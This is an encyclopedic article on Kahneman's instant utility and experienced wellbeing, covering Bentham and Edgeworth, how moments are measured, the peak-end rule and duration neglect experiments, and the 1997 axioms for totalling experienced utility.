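# Kahneman's instant utility and the measurement of experienced wellbeing

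## Two meanings of utility, from Bentham to Kahneman

Instant utility is how good or bad a single moment feels to the person living through it. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, used it as a unit of measurement. He argued that a researcher with a record of enough moments can work out how good or bad a longer stretch of life was, such as a medical procedure, a holiday or a year. The idea is part of an old dispute over whether a measure of wellbeing should count the moments of a life, the memory of them, or the person's own judgement of how life is going.

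Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) set out the idea formally in *Back to Bentham* and introduced it with an example that the economist Paul Romer had suggested. A patient with unusually profound amnesia has two toasters, a normal one on the right and one on the left that gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls back his hand, so the shock evidently hurts. By the next morning he has forgotten it and doesn't expect another, so he is indifferent between the two toasters.

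An economist who saw only the patient's choices would conclude that the toasters are worth the same to him. They do have equal decision utility, which is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. But their experienced utility, the pleasure or pain an outcome brings to the person who lives through it, is very different. Because the man has amnesia, nobody can explain his indifference by supposing that he likes shocks or thinks the toast is worth them. Kahneman and his co-authors believed that people with ordinary memories make similar mistakes, and they based this belief on experiments about remembered pain.

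### Bentham's pleasure and Edgeworth's instrument

Experienced utility is the older of the two meanings. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham defined utility as the property by which an object tends to produce pleasure or happiness, or to prevent pain. Kahneman instead used the word for the pleasure itself. Bentham also opened the book by claiming that "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure" show people what they ought to do and determine what they in fact do.

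If the second half of that claim is true, choices are good evidence of pleasure, and Bentham used them that way. *Back to Kahneman* (Read, 2024) quotes a passage in which Bentham counts a pleasure that comes from money as equal to one that does not if a man would as soon enjoy the one as the other. Read concludes that Bentham saw no difference between what people choose and what they enjoy, and that the distinction is Kahneman's own. Kahneman's return to Bentham was therefore only partial. He and his co-authors adopted pleasure and pain as things to measure but rejected the idea that they govern all conduct. They proposed to judge outcomes by pleasure and pain only where a separate value judgement makes these the relevant standard.

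Bentham had described pleasures as varying in intensity and duration, among other ways. The economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth put these two on a graph. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) he imagined "a psychophysical machine", which he called a hedonimeter, that continually registers the intensity of a person's pleasure. Its reading fluctuates with the passions, steadies during intellectual work, and sometimes stays near zero for hours. The machine traces this reading on a surface moving at a constant speed, so distance along the surface represents time. The quantity of happiness between two moments is the area between the curve and the zero line. In modern notation, if u(t) is the intensity of pleasure at time t, happiness from time a to time b is the integral of u(t) from a to b. Two hours at an intensity of 3 would come to 6 units.

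Edgeworth needed a unit for the vertical axis and chose the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice. He treated all such increases as equal but admitted that he could not prove they were. According to Colander (2007), in *Retrospectives*, Edgeworth held that utility was directly measurable and looked to new work in "physio-psychology" to make this possible. His confidence came from psychophysics, the study of how the strength of a sensation depends on the physical stimulus. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) traces his project to that field and to evolutionary biology, and describes how he modelled individuals as "quasi-Fechnerian" functions, after the psychophysicist Gustav Fechner, that included each person's capacity for pleasure.

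No such instrument appeared, and economists gradually stopped using the word in Bentham's sense. Kahneman and colleagues give the two standard arguments for dropping it. One is that nobody can observe or measure a private feeling. The other is that nobody has to, because rational people who want pleasure will choose what brings it, so their choices contain all the information economists need. Utility became a quantity that economists infer from choices and then use to explain them. Doubts about this approach returned before Kahneman took them up. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, credits March with suggesting in 1978 that an outcome's value in a decision typically differs from its value in experience.

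The toaster example answers only the second argument. The patient chooses freely, would presumably rather avoid pain, and still gets the shock. But an observer knows that the shock feels bad only from the gasp and the quick movement of the hand. The example therefore already assumes that outsiders can read feelings to some extent, so the argument about measurement needs a separate reply.

### Instant, remembered, predicted and total utility

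Experienced utility covers several quantities, which are easiest to distinguish with an example. Kahneman and his co-authors mention a safari in Kenya, followed at home by evenings of slides and storytelling. Suppose a woman is thinking of booking such a trip. Its predicted utility is how much she believes she will enjoy it. Its decision utility shows in what she does, such as how much she is willing to pay or whether she chooses Kenya over a week at the coast.

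Once she is there, every moment has an instant utility. She might report a feeling near the top of the scale when a lion walks past the jeep, and one somewhat below neutral when she is stuck in the afternoon heat with a flat tyre. The full record of these values over the trip is the trip's utility profile. If a friend asks a month later how the holiday was, the overall verdict she gives is the trip's remembered utility.

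Total utility also refers to the holiday as a whole, but an analyst calculates it from the utility profile instead of asking the woman to report it. The calculation follows stated rules, which in the 1997 theory amount to adding up the moments, each weighted by how long it lasted. Total utility is a normative concept because it depends on a view of how moments ought to count towards the value of the whole. The other four quantities are facts about her, which a researcher can try to establish from her reports, her body or her choices. She may remember the trip as wonderful even when the calculated total is low, and this difference doesn't mean that either was measured wrongly.

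Kahneman and his co-authors define a temporally extended outcome as one or more episodes that an analyst evaluates together. The safari can be such an outcome on its own or together with the slide evenings. If the woman feels pleasure while she tells her friends about the lion one evening, that pleasure is instant utility, and it counts towards the total if the outcome includes that evening. Read distinguishes this "remembering utility" from remembered utility, which is a judgement about the past and may come with no feeling.

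### How researchers measure a moment

Total utility in this scheme depends on the profile, so measuring it requires measuring individual moments. The simplest method is to ask people. Kahneman and Riis's *Living, and thinking about it* (2005) defines instant utility, which Kahneman later called moment utility, as the true answer to the question "how good or bad is your experience now?"

In the studies that Kahneman and his co-authors drew on in 1997, researchers asked this question in several ways. Patients at a Toronto hospital reported their discomfort every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy. People watching short films moved a sliding knob to show how pleasant or unpleasant each moment was. People with a hand in cold water rated their pain on a "discomfort meter" from 0 (no pain) to 14 (intolerable pain). To study daily life, researchers had begun giving participants a beeper that prompted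 them to note down what they were experiencing.

Constantly rating an experience might change it. In several of the studies, having to report ratings had little or no effect on how people later evaluated the episode as a whole. This is reassuring, but it is only indirect evidence about the experience in the moment.

Bodily signs are a second source of evidence. Researchers can measure subtle facial expressions objectively, and the amnesic patient's gasp is a crude sign of the same sort. In 2005 Kahneman and Riis thought the most promising sign was an asymmetry in the electrical activity of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. An electroencephalogram (EEG) detects this asymmetry from the scalp, and the psychologist Richard Davidson and his team had tested it extensively as a measure of the balance between positive and negative feelings. No portable device existed yet, but Kahneman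 and Riis considered one technically feasible, and it would have come fairly close to Edgeworth's machine. Reports and bodily measures correlate imperfectly, so no single sign is conclusive. Kahneman and colleagues proposed using the variation that the measures share as the working definition of instant utility.

### The case that reports are measurements

In 1997, Kahneman and his co-authors defended treating a number on a discomfort meter as a measurement, arguing that psychologists routinely measure private experiences. The loudness of a noise and the felt temperature of a limb are as subjective as pain, yet psychophysicists have long plotted them against physical quantities. Reported intensity often follows a power function, in which sensation equals a constant times the physical magnitude raised to an exponent that differs between senses. With an exponent of one half, for example, a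 stimulus has to become four times as strong for the sensation to double. These functions have a similar form in different people, which is the main argument for regarding the experiences as measurable. Kahneman and his co-authors pointed out that the pleasure of drinking sugar solutions and the pain of electric shocks follow orderly functions of the same kind.

The argument is strong against the claim that feelings can't be measured at all, but weaker as support for comparing feelings between people. Two people's pain could rise along curves of the same shape while one of them suffers twice as much at every point. Kahneman and his co-authors had some further evidence from 53 of the colonoscopy patients, whose discomfort was estimated every minute by an observer instead of by the patient. A summary of the observer's estimates predicted the patients' own later evaluations with a correlation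 of .71, so observers could tell fairly well which patients were having a worse time. But a constant gap between two scales doesn't affect their correlation, so the result leaves open whether one person's 7 means the same as another's.

Kahneman and his co-authors relied heavily on the neutral point in the middle of the scale, using felt temperature as their model. Hot and cold differ in quality, as pleasure and distress do, so a scale from very hot to very cold is two scales joined at a distinctive point, "neither hot nor cold". In a standard demonstration, a person puts one hand in warm water and the other in warmer water. After a while, both hands feel the same, neither hot nor cold, even though the water temperatures differ. "Neither pleasant nor unpleasant" would then be a natural zero for feelings, which researchers could use to match one person's experiences across time and, more tentatively,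 to compare different people.

The calculation also needs the zero. Without it, an analyst can say that one hour was better than another, but not whether an extra hour made the whole outcome better or worse. The basic version of the 1997 theory requires little more than ratings that can rank any two moments and reliably identify the neutral state. Kahneman and his co-authors concluded that measuring experienced utility is "a difficult technical problem, not a hopeless quest".

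### Does the neutral point move?

The pail example also raises an objection. The hands feel neutral because they have adapted to the water, and people adapt to many other things. Mitrouchev imagines someone who becomes rich enough to afford caviar and no longer gets the same pleasure from tuna. If her sense of what is neutral has risen with her income, her ratings from before and after are on different scales, and adding or comparing them makes little sense.

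The 1997 paper replies that adaptation changes which stimulus feels neutral, but not the neutral feeling itself. On this view, the woman's lower rating for tuna is correct because she does enjoy it less. Kahneman, in his chapter *Objective happiness* (1999), likewise held that the zero point keeps its meaning across contexts. He added that some apparent adaptation may come from a "satisfaction treadmill", in which people's feelings improve with their circumstances, but they also raise their standards for calling themselves satisfied.

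That second idea explains why answers about satisfaction might stay flat while moments get better, but it also casts doubt on ratings of the moments. If people can raise their standard for "satisfied", they might also raise their standard for "pleasant". If the woman rated tuna lower than before, her ratings alone could not show whether the pleasure had faded or she had become a harsher judge. A bodily measure might, and Kahneman and Riis wanted to use the EEG to correct for differences in how people put feelings into words. Mitrouchev accepts that the problem is slight in a short experiment such as the colonoscopy study, where nobody has time to adapt in a lasting way, but thinks the theory would be quite restricted if it worked only in such cases. Kahneman and his co-authors assumed a constant scale, but conceded that this assumption would probably fail for comparisons as distant as a person's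 experiences as a baby and as an adult.

### One scale for every feeling

The other objection concerns the scale. Bentham listed 14 simple pleasures, including those of piety and malevolence, and a similar list of simple pains, and believed that all of them could be measured on a common scale. Kahneman's method requires ordinary people to make similar comparisons when they rate their experiences. According to Kahneman and Riis, people must be able to place a headache, a stab of guilt, a lovely piece of music and a hopeful thought consistently on the same scale, and to give each its proper weight when several occur at once. They acknowledged that this might be too much to ask of untrained introspection.

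It is also unclear whether good and bad feelings are opposites. In their *Preface* to the 1999 collection *Well-Being*, Kahneman, Diener and Schwarz noted that different chemical messengers in the brain appear to carry pleasure and pain, and left open whether the two form a single dimension or separate ones. In his own chapter in that book, Kahneman proposed that the brain continuously evaluates the current state as good or bad. He accepted that separate systems for good and bad can be active together, but maintained that a single value for each moment is still useful. Mitrouchev reports that elsewhere in the chapter Kahneman called this a "tolerable oversimplification".

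His main defence came from behaviour. Pleasure works as a "go" signal and pain as a "stop" signal, and an animal that is both hungry and afraid must either approach the food or stay away. Kahneman and Riis argued that the brain must convert different experiences into a common currency to resolve such conflicts. People may find it hard to compare how intense guilt and a headache are, but they can more easily tell whether a moment is good or bad on balance. Kahneman and Riis suggested asking them whether they are impatient for the present situation to end or would prefer it to continue. This question applies to boredom and absorption as readily as to pain. They admitted that the answer also reflects what people expect to come next.

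Kahneman and Riis say that the best rationale for a single dimension of experienced utility may be its relation to decision utility. This defence is awkward because the toaster example was meant to separate the two. Animals can choose, which shows that something in the brain weighs their options on one scale, but they may not feel the result as a single degree of pleasure. Kahneman considered this an empirical question, and compared it to judging the loudness of sounds that differ in pitch and timbre, which is harder than judging similar sounds but possible. Mitrouchev doubts that evidence alone can decide what it would mean to compare the taste of chocolate with the sadness of the person eating it.

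Read raises this objection to the existing data. The colonoscopy patients rated their pain, but they may also have felt fear, hope or even curiosity, which a pain scale could have missed. Asking how good or bad the moment is overall would partly address this, though people may still answer based on whatever has their attention. Kahneman and Riis advised against relying on any single question. They recommended asking about distinct feelings such as anger, boredom, pride and affection, each with its own causes and consequences, and regarded the summary figure as useful but incomplete.

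## Experiments on how people remember pain and pleasure

In a series of studies in the 1990s, Kahneman and several colleagues compared records of how each minute of an episode felt with what people said about the episode afterwards. They reported two regularities. According to the peak-end rule, the average of how an episode felt at its most intense moment and at its end predicts its remembered utility. According to duration neglect, an episode's length has little or no independent effect on how people evaluate it afterwards. Later evidence supports duration neglect more firmly than it supports a special role for the peak and the end.

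### Short and long films

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed 32 students film clips without plots. Six of the test clips were pleasant, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and six were unpleasant, such as a medical film of an amputation. Each clip had a short version and a long version about three times its length. The short and long versions averaged about 37 and 110 seconds for the pleasant clips, and about 29 and 84 seconds for the unpleasant ones. Each student saw half of the clips in the long version and half in the short one, rated each moment with the sliding knob, and then marked on a line how much pleasure or discomfort the whole clip had given.

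The combination of peak and end correlated with these overall marks at .78 for the pleasant films (the 1997 paper gives .77) and .69 for the unpleasant ones, where 1 would be perfect prediction. With peak and end held constant, the correlation between a film's length and its overall mark was .06 for pleasant films and −.02 for unpleasant ones. The students had noticed the difference in length, since they estimated the long versions to be twice as long as the short ones.

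The unpleasant films fit the peak-end rule less well. Students rated the long versions as somewhat worse because their discomfort grew as the images went on, reaching a higher peak. The peak alone predicted their evaluations better (.76) than peak and end together. Peaks and ends were so similar in these clips that the experiment could hardly separate their effects.

One of the pleasant films, which showed waves breaking on a beach, got a lower average rating from viewers of the long version (45 out of 100) than from viewers of the short version (51), even though the average moment-by-moment ratings stayed positive to the end. Only 16 people saw each version, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

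Fredrickson and Kahneman also worried that people might take a question about overall discomfort to mean the worst discomfort, so they asked another 96 students to rank the clips for a future videotape that should be as pleasant as possible, or at least minimally unpleasant. A clip's length again had only a slight effect on its ranking, with correlations of .11 and .12 among students who ranked the clips from memory.

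### Short and long colonoscopies

Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern in the Toronto colonoscopy patients. The examinations lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, with an average of 23. Afterwards the patients rated the "total amount of pain experienced". Kahneman and colleagues reported in 1997 that this rating correlated with the average of peak and end pain at .67, but was almost unrelated to the length of the procedure, with a correlation of .03.

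The doctors, who had watched the whole examination and felt none of the pain, also neglected duration. Their judgments of whether each patient should have had more anaesthetic correlated at only .05 with how long the procedure had lasted.

### Choosing the longer pain

A further experiment tested which episode people choose to repeat, as well as what they say about it. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues gave 32 male students two painful trials in varying order. In the short trial, a student held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds and then kept it there for another 30 while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to about 15°C, which most students still found unpleasant. The researchers then announced a third trial and let each student decide which of the first two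 to repeat.

Of the 32 students, 22 (69%) chose the long trial, although it contained all the pain of the short one and more. For 21 students the pain eased noticeably during the extra half-minute, from 8.5 to 4.4 on average on a scale that ended at 14, and 17 of them chose the long trial. The other 11 felt little or no relief, and only 5 of them chose it. The peak-end rule accounts for this split, because the two trials had much the same peak for both groups, but the long one had a milder end only for the students whose pain eased. When the researchers repeated the experiment without asking for ratings during the trials, 24 of 37 people preferred the long one, so rating the pain had not created the preference.

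From interviews, the students did not seem to have been trying to prove their toughness, and all of them took their hands out quickly once they were allowed to. Relief does not explain their choices either, since it was stronger after the short trial. Confusion about time may have played some part. Six students thought the long trial had been the shorter one, nine noticed no difference, and only 17 judged the durations correctly. After comparing the durations, one student muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." But the students' choices correlated only weakly with their judgements of duration (.16) and strongly with which trial they remembered as less uncomfortable (.80).

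Schreiber and Kahneman found similar choices with unpleasant sounds. In one pair, one sound was a ten-second noise at 78 decibels, and the other was the same noise followed by four more seconds at 66 decibels. Listeners tended to choose the longer sound in such pairs when asked which they would rather hear again. The two sounds in a pair played one right after the other, and each listener made ten choices, five of them between a long sound and a short one. The preference did not change with practice.

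### Snapshots instead of a running total

Kahneman and colleagues explained these results by proposing that people construct a representative moment of an episode and judge the whole episode by how they feel about that moment. They compared the moment to a collage because it combines the peak and the end. Fredrickson and Kahneman compared the memory to a few photographs taken from a film. Photographs don't preserve the film's running time, so a person can know how long an episode lasted without that knowledge affecting how the remembered images feel.

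In an earlier experiment, Varey and Kahneman (1992) showed people discomfort ratings that someone else had supposedly given every five minutes, on a scale from 0 to 10. People judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be much less unpleasant than the series 2-5-8. The longer series adds five minutes at a discomfort of 4 to the shorter one, so its ratings total 19 instead of 15, but its peak-end average is 6 instead of 8. This judgement, like the choices in the cold-water experiment, violates temporal monotonicity, the principle that adding a painful period cannot make an episode better and adding a pleasant one cannot make it worse.

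The plain average of the ratings also falls, from 5 to 4.75. Any rule that averages moments can break temporal monotonicity, because adding milder moments lowers the average. The reversals are therefore good evidence that people don't add up the moments of an episode, but by themselves they are much weaker evidence that the peak and the end carry special weight.

People seem to accept temporal monotonicity when they can see that it applies. In unpublished experiments that Kahneman and colleagues described in 1997, people who chose between hypothetical profiles of a long and a short painful trial almost always picked the short one. Most people who judged such profiles one at a time followed the peak-end rule instead. The cold-water students were more like this second group, because they compared two memories, and neither memory made it obvious that one trial contained the other. Kahneman and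 colleagues therefore regarded the students' choice as a mistake. They doubted that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have preferred to keep a hand in the slowly warming water.

### A randomised trial with 682 patients

If a milder ending improves the memory of pain, doctors could use one to help patients remember an examination as less unpleasant. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman tested this on 682 outpatients in *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003). For a randomly selected half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. These extra minutes hurt less than the examination itself. Staff opened the envelope with the patient's assignment only at the final stage, so it could not influence the earlier ones, and patients never learned which procedure they had received.

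The change lengthened the procedure by about a minute on average. Pain in the last three minutes averaged 1.7 out of 10 with the longer procedure and 2.5 with the ordinary one, while the worst pain was about 8 in both groups. Afterwards, patients who had the longer procedure rated their total discomfort at 4.4 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.9 for the others. This effect is reliable but small, about a fifth of the standard deviation, which measures how widely patients differ. After the longer procedure, 8.3% of patients ranked the colonoscopy as worse than all seven other unpleasant experiences on a list, compared with 14.0% after the ordinary one.

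The evidence on later behaviour is weaker. Over a median of 5.3 years, 53% of the patients with the milder ending returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and any abnormal findings, the odds of returning were 41% higher after the milder ending, with a confidence interval from 2% to 96%. The benefit appeared among the 426 patients who had few medical reasons to come back, of whom 43% returned after the milder ending and 32% after the ordinary one. Among the rest, 72% returned after the milder ending and 71% after the ordinary one.

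The trial also produced a result that fits poorly with the peak-end rule. Patients' remembered discomfort correlated more strongly with their average pain over the whole procedure (.56) than with their peak pain (.44) or final pain (.33). Peak and final pain combined might have predicted remembered discomfort better than either alone, but the average was evidently a serious alternative.

### The peak and the end against the plain average

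*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes from studies of how people evaluate past experiences. The peak-end measure correlated with the overall evaluation at .581 (confidence interval .487 to .661), so it accounts for about a third of the variation in those evaluations. The average of all moments predicted them about as well, while the beginning, the least intense moment and the general trend predicted them less well. Duration had almost no effect.

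This near tie is hard to interpret. A person whose worst moment was terrible has usually had a bad time overall, so peaks and ends would predict evaluations even if memory tracked the average and gave them no special weight. A stricter test is whether the peak and the end improve a prediction that already uses the average.

Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) applied this test to daily life in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*. They contacted 1,889 people in four German and Polish samples four or five times a day for four weeks and collected 131,575 ratings of momentary happiness. At the end, everyone rated their general happiness. Some also rated their happiness over the past four weeks, and others estimated the average of their momentary ratings. The table shows how much of the variation in these answers could be predicted from the average momentary rating alone,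 and how much could be predicted when each person's happiest and last moments were added.

| Question at the end of the study | Average alone | Average, peak and end |
|---|---|---|
| How happy are you in general? | 45.7% | 48.1% |
| How happy were you over the past four weeks? | 34.2% | 34.9% |
| What was your average rating? | 54.9% | 55.1% |

The peak and the end had a statistically clear but small effect on the first answer. Only the end detectably affected the answer about the past four weeks, and neither detectably affected the estimated average. So the peak-end rule worked best for the question that was least about the four weeks. Scharbert and colleagues often found larger effects when they used a person's happiest and last weeks instead of single moments. But they pointed out that a week is a quarter of the whole period and overlaps heavily with the average.

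Looking back over the four weeks, participants did remember more happiness than they had reported at the time, and much more anxiety and stress. Giving extra weight to intense moments could produce all of these errors, but the researchers left any connection with the peak-end rule to future work.

### Holidays, meals and conversations

The 1990s experiments used brief episodes in which people sat or lay still and felt mostly good or mostly bad. Most experiences people want to evaluate are longer and more varied. Kemp, Burt and Furneaux (2008) found little or no peak-end effect in memories of holidays, and Rode, Rozin and Durlach (2007) found the same for enjoyable meals. People may spend the last day of a holiday packing and waiting in airports, which few would consider representative of the trip.

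The end of an experience seems to influence people's evaluations more when they think of it as the end. In an experiment that Fredrickson and Kahneman describe, Fredrickson had new acquaintances talk for several hours. Those who believed they would not meet again evaluated the whole relationship much as they had felt during the final conversation. The final conversation had no such influence on those who expected to continue another day. Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001) found that endings also strongly affected judgements of entire lives. People rated an invented life that ended early, at a very happy time, as more desirable than the same life with five more years that were pleasant but less happy.

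Peaks can also lose their influence on how people remember an experience. In Carmon and Kahneman's study of simulated queues, people who joined an unusually short queue felt hopeful for quite a while, then disappointed when it moved slowly. Their later evaluations reflected the disappointment but not the earlier pleasure. In her review of the research, *Extracting meaning from past affective experiences* (2000), Fredrickson called the evidence for the peak-end rule "robust, but qualified".

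Memories of a holiday can guide choices even if the peak-end rule doesn't describe them well. Scharbert and colleagues cite Wirtz and co-authors (2003) as evidence that retrospective reports predict people's decisions better than momentary ratings do.

### Duration neglect without the peak-end rule

Duration neglect does not depend on the peak-end rule. If people remember an episode by its average intensity, its length still doesn't affect the memory, because an hour at a pain of 4 has the same average as ten minutes at 4. In the trial with 682 patients, average pain was no lower in long procedures than in short ones, so the long ones involved more total pain. Yet length correlated with remembered discomfort at only .10. Sedation doesn't explain this, since the correlation was .01 among patients who received no anaesthetic.

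The researchers who discovered duration neglect also suggested limits to it. Kahneman and colleagues expected duration to count when an episode is much longer or shorter than people had anticipated. Redelmeier and colleagues added cases in which people notice time more than anything else, such as a wait for surgery, and cases in which pain grows with time, such as labour. People also agree that duration matters when someone draws their attention to it.

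It is less certain how far the finding extends to episodes lasting months or years. The study of daily happiness does not test this, because it followed everyone for about four weeks. Fredrickson and Kahneman raised the case of prisoners who gradually adapt to prison. If their later years feel less bad than their first, a long sentence might leave a milder memory than a short one, but the two researchers did not know whether it does.

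## The 1997 theory of adding moments into a total

The students who chose the longer cold-water trial made a mistake only if there is some standard by which that trial was worse. Kahneman and colleagues proposed one in 1997. They stated a few axioms that the total utility of an episode ought to satisfy, and proved that anyone who accepts them must calculate it by adding up the episode's moments. They suggested two ways to understand "ought". The first is that people can judge past episodes well or badly, just as they can speak grammatically or ungrammatically. The second is for economists who prefer to reserve such standards for decisions, and who can instead think of total utility as what a benevolent social planner would try to maximise.

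Fredrickson and Kahneman had used the example of a patient who has a painful injection every day to show why adding is attractive. If nine injections are worse than seven by the pain of two injections, then each injection adds its own pain to the total, however many came before it. Most experiences don't come in identical units, so a general theory has to deal with feelings that change from moment to moment.

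### The four axioms

A utility profile f gives the instant utility f(t) at each time t of an episode, with 0 for a neutral moment. The profile f & g is f followed directly by g. The notation f ≽ g means that the total utility of f is at least as high as that of g, f ≻ g means that it is higher, and f ~ g means that the two are equal.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adding a neutral period changes nothing. | f & n ~ f and n & f ~ f, where n is 0 throughout |
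| 2 | Raising instant utility never lowers the total. | If f(t) ≥ g(t) at every t, then f ≽ g |
| 3 | Replacing a part by a better part improves the whole. | If f ≻ g, then f & h ≻ g & h and h & f ≻ h & g |
| 4 | Raising two profiles by the same amount for the same length of time leaves their ranking unchanged. | If f ≽ g, then f + c during A ≽ g + c during B, where A and B are equally long |

Axiom 1 lets an analyst compare episodes of different lengths by padding the shorter one with neutral time. It also rules out discounting the future. Someone who discounts would value a concert less if an hour of neutral waiting came before it, because the pleasure would arrive later, but under Axiom 1 the wait makes no difference to total utility. The assumption that equal moments count equally whenever they occur is called time neutrality. Kahneman and colleagues also built it into their definition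 of a profile, which measures time from the start of each episode rather than by calendar date.

Axiom 3 implies separability, which means that the value of one period's profile does not depend on the profiles before or after it. If an afternoon at the beach has a higher total than an afternoon at the office, replacing the office with the beach must improve the day, whether the morning was wonderful or dreadful. The morning can affect the afternoon's value only by changing how the afternoon feels.

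Axiom 4 requires a one-point improvement lasting ten minutes to matter equally whether it lifts someone from −8 to −7 or from 2 to 3. That makes sense only if the ratings are cardinal, meaning that equal distances on the scale stand for equal differences in feeling. Ordinal ratings only rank moments from worse to better.

### From the axioms to an integral

According to Theorem 1, Axioms 1, 2 and 3 hold if and only if total utility ranks profiles by the integral of v(u(t)) over time, where u(t) is instant utility. The function v converts each rating into the value it contributes per unit of time. It must be nondecreasing, so that a better moment never counts for less than a worse one, and v(0) must be 0. The theorem also requires continuity, which prevents tiny changes in instant utility from changing the ranking abruptly.

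According to Theorem 2, Axioms 1, 2 and 4 hold if and only if total utility ranks profiles by the integral of u(t) itself. With cardinal ratings, the analyst can therefore use the area under the curve, as Edgeworth described, without converting the ratings first. The theorem omits Axiom 3 because the proof derives the separability it needs from Axioms 1 and 4. Critics who reject separability therefore can't avoid it by using the cardinal version.

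The proof of Theorem 1 shows why separability leads to a sum. It starts with an episode divided into at least three equal parts, with instant utility constant within each part, at levels x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. Under Axiom 3, whether a trade-off between some parts improves the episode doesn't depend on the other parts. For example, if losing one point in the first hour and gaining two in the second leaves a three-hour episode as good as before, this stays true however good or bad the third hour is. The economist W. M. Gorman had shown in 1968 that a ranking with this kind of independence can always be represented by a sum, V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + … + Vₙ(xₙ), with a separate function for each part.

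Axiom 1 makes all these functions the same. A pleasant hour followed by two neutral ones has the same total as two neutral hours followed by the pleasant one, because neutral hours don't change the total. Dividing the common function by the length of one part gives v, and Axiom 2 makes v nondecreasing. As the parts get shorter, the sum becomes an integral.

The integral of instant utility depends only on how much time a person spends at each level. Rearranging the moments therefore leaves the total unchanged, which is Corollary 1 and the main source of controversy. Corollary 2, temporal monotonicity, needs only Axioms 1 and 2. Adding 30 neutral seconds to a painful episode doesn't change the total, and making those seconds painful cannot raise it. Since this argument doesn't use separability, someone who thinks that order matters can still accept it.

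### The cold-water trials under the theory

A simplified version of the cold-water experiment shows how much the sum and the peak-end rule can differ. Suppose pain stays at 8.5 for the first 60 seconds of both trials. In the long trial, it then falls at a constant rate to 4.4 over another 30 seconds, as it did on average for the students who felt relief.

| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
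| Total pain (rating × seconds) | 510 | 703.5 |
| Peak-end average | 8.5 | 6.45 |

The short trial contains 8.5 × 60 = 510 units of pain. In the long trial, the extra 30 seconds have an average pain of 6.45 and add 193.5 units. The long trial therefore has 38% more total pain, but its peak-end average is about a quarter lower.

This calculation treats the discomfort meter as cardinal, but its result doesn't depend on that assumption. The first 60 seconds contribute the same amount to both totals, and the extra seconds can't have a positive value because they all lie below neutral. The short trial therefore has the better total under any admissible v that counts the added pain as bad. The trials could tie only if v gave no weight even to a pain of 8.5, in which case neither trial would count as painful at all.

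### What ordinal ratings leave open

Other comparisons do depend on v, such as ten minutes at a pain of 4 against four minutes at a pain of 8. If v is linear, the longer episode is worse, at 40 units against 32. If v squares the pain rating, the shorter episode is worse, at 4 × 64 = 256 against 10 × 16 = 160. The shorter episode is worse whenever a minute at 8 counts for more than two and a half times as much as a minute at 4. Ordinal ratings can't establish that ratio, because they show only that 8 is worse than 4.

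Ordinal ratings can rank two episodes when one spends at least as long as the other at or above every level of pain. The long cold-water trial meets this condition when compared with the short one, so it is worse under any v that counts the added pain. In the other example, one episode has more time at 4 or above and the other has more time at 8, so ordinal ratings cannot rank them. Kahneman and Riis, discussing comparisons between populations, described such crossings as rare, but a choice between a short, intense pain and a long, mild one always involves a crossing.

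To settle these cases, an analyst can ask how much time at one level is as bad as a minute at another. If one minute at 8 is as bad as three minutes at 4, then four minutes at 8 are as bad as twelve at 4, and so worse than ten at 4. Kahneman and Riis pointed out that quality-adjusted life years, a standard measure in health economics, use the same method. Someone who judges ten years on dialysis to have the same utility as eight years in perfect health gives each year on dialysis a weight of 0.8. But people who neglect duration when they look back on an episode are unlikely to make these judgements well from memory, so they would have to compare the profiles explicitly.

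Durations also matter when an episode mixes pleasure with pain. If the pain lasts five times as long as the pleasure, the pleasure must be on average more than five times as intense, after conversion by v, for the total to be positive. Kahneman and colleagues suspected that duration neglect helps explain why some addicts don't regret their addiction.

### The order of events and the order of feelings

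People care about the order in which good and bad things happen to them. Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, found that people choosing between explicit sequences of outcomes don't value a sequence as the sum of its parts. Kahneman and colleagues accepted that separability, the assumption that each part adds value independently of the others, is unreasonable for outcomes. For example, a person's preference between a strenuous walk and a book in the afternoon depends on whether they spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer.

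They replied that the theory adds up feelings, which already reflect the order of events. Kahneman and Riis gave the example of a rich lunch and a game of tennis. Tennis is much less enjoyable straight after the lunch, so the two orders produce different instant utilities and different totals. Winning $1,000 is a thrill, but less of one for someone who won $1 million the month before. That person might need to win $100,000 to feel the pleasure that $1,000 would have brought before the million. If so, winning $1,000 and then $1 million has the same total as winning $1 million and then $100,000, provided the million feels equally good in both cases.

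Mitrouchev finds this reply unsatisfying and offers a counterexample. John plays football and then has a beer, rating the game 6 and the beer 7. If he had drunk the beer first, he would have rated it 5 and the game −3, because running with a full stomach is unpleasant. The totals are 13 and 2, so Mitrouchev asks how the order can be irrelevant. But the order of events changed the ratings, as Kahneman's reply predicts. A counterexample to separability would need the same feelings in a different order, such as a 6 followed by a 7 and a 7 followed by a 6, and a reason to think one order better than the other.

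Mitrouchev also discusses a thought experiment of Kahneman's from 2000. Someone wins two unexpected prizes, $500 and $10,000, and then suddenly dies or loses his memory. It seems better for him to win the small prize first, because he will enjoy it more than he would after the large one. But if we know only that he had two pleasures, one much greater than the other, Kahneman saw no compelling reason to care which came first. Mitrouchev wonders what the death or amnesia adds. It prevents either pleasure from affecting how he feels later, so there are only the two pleasures to compare.

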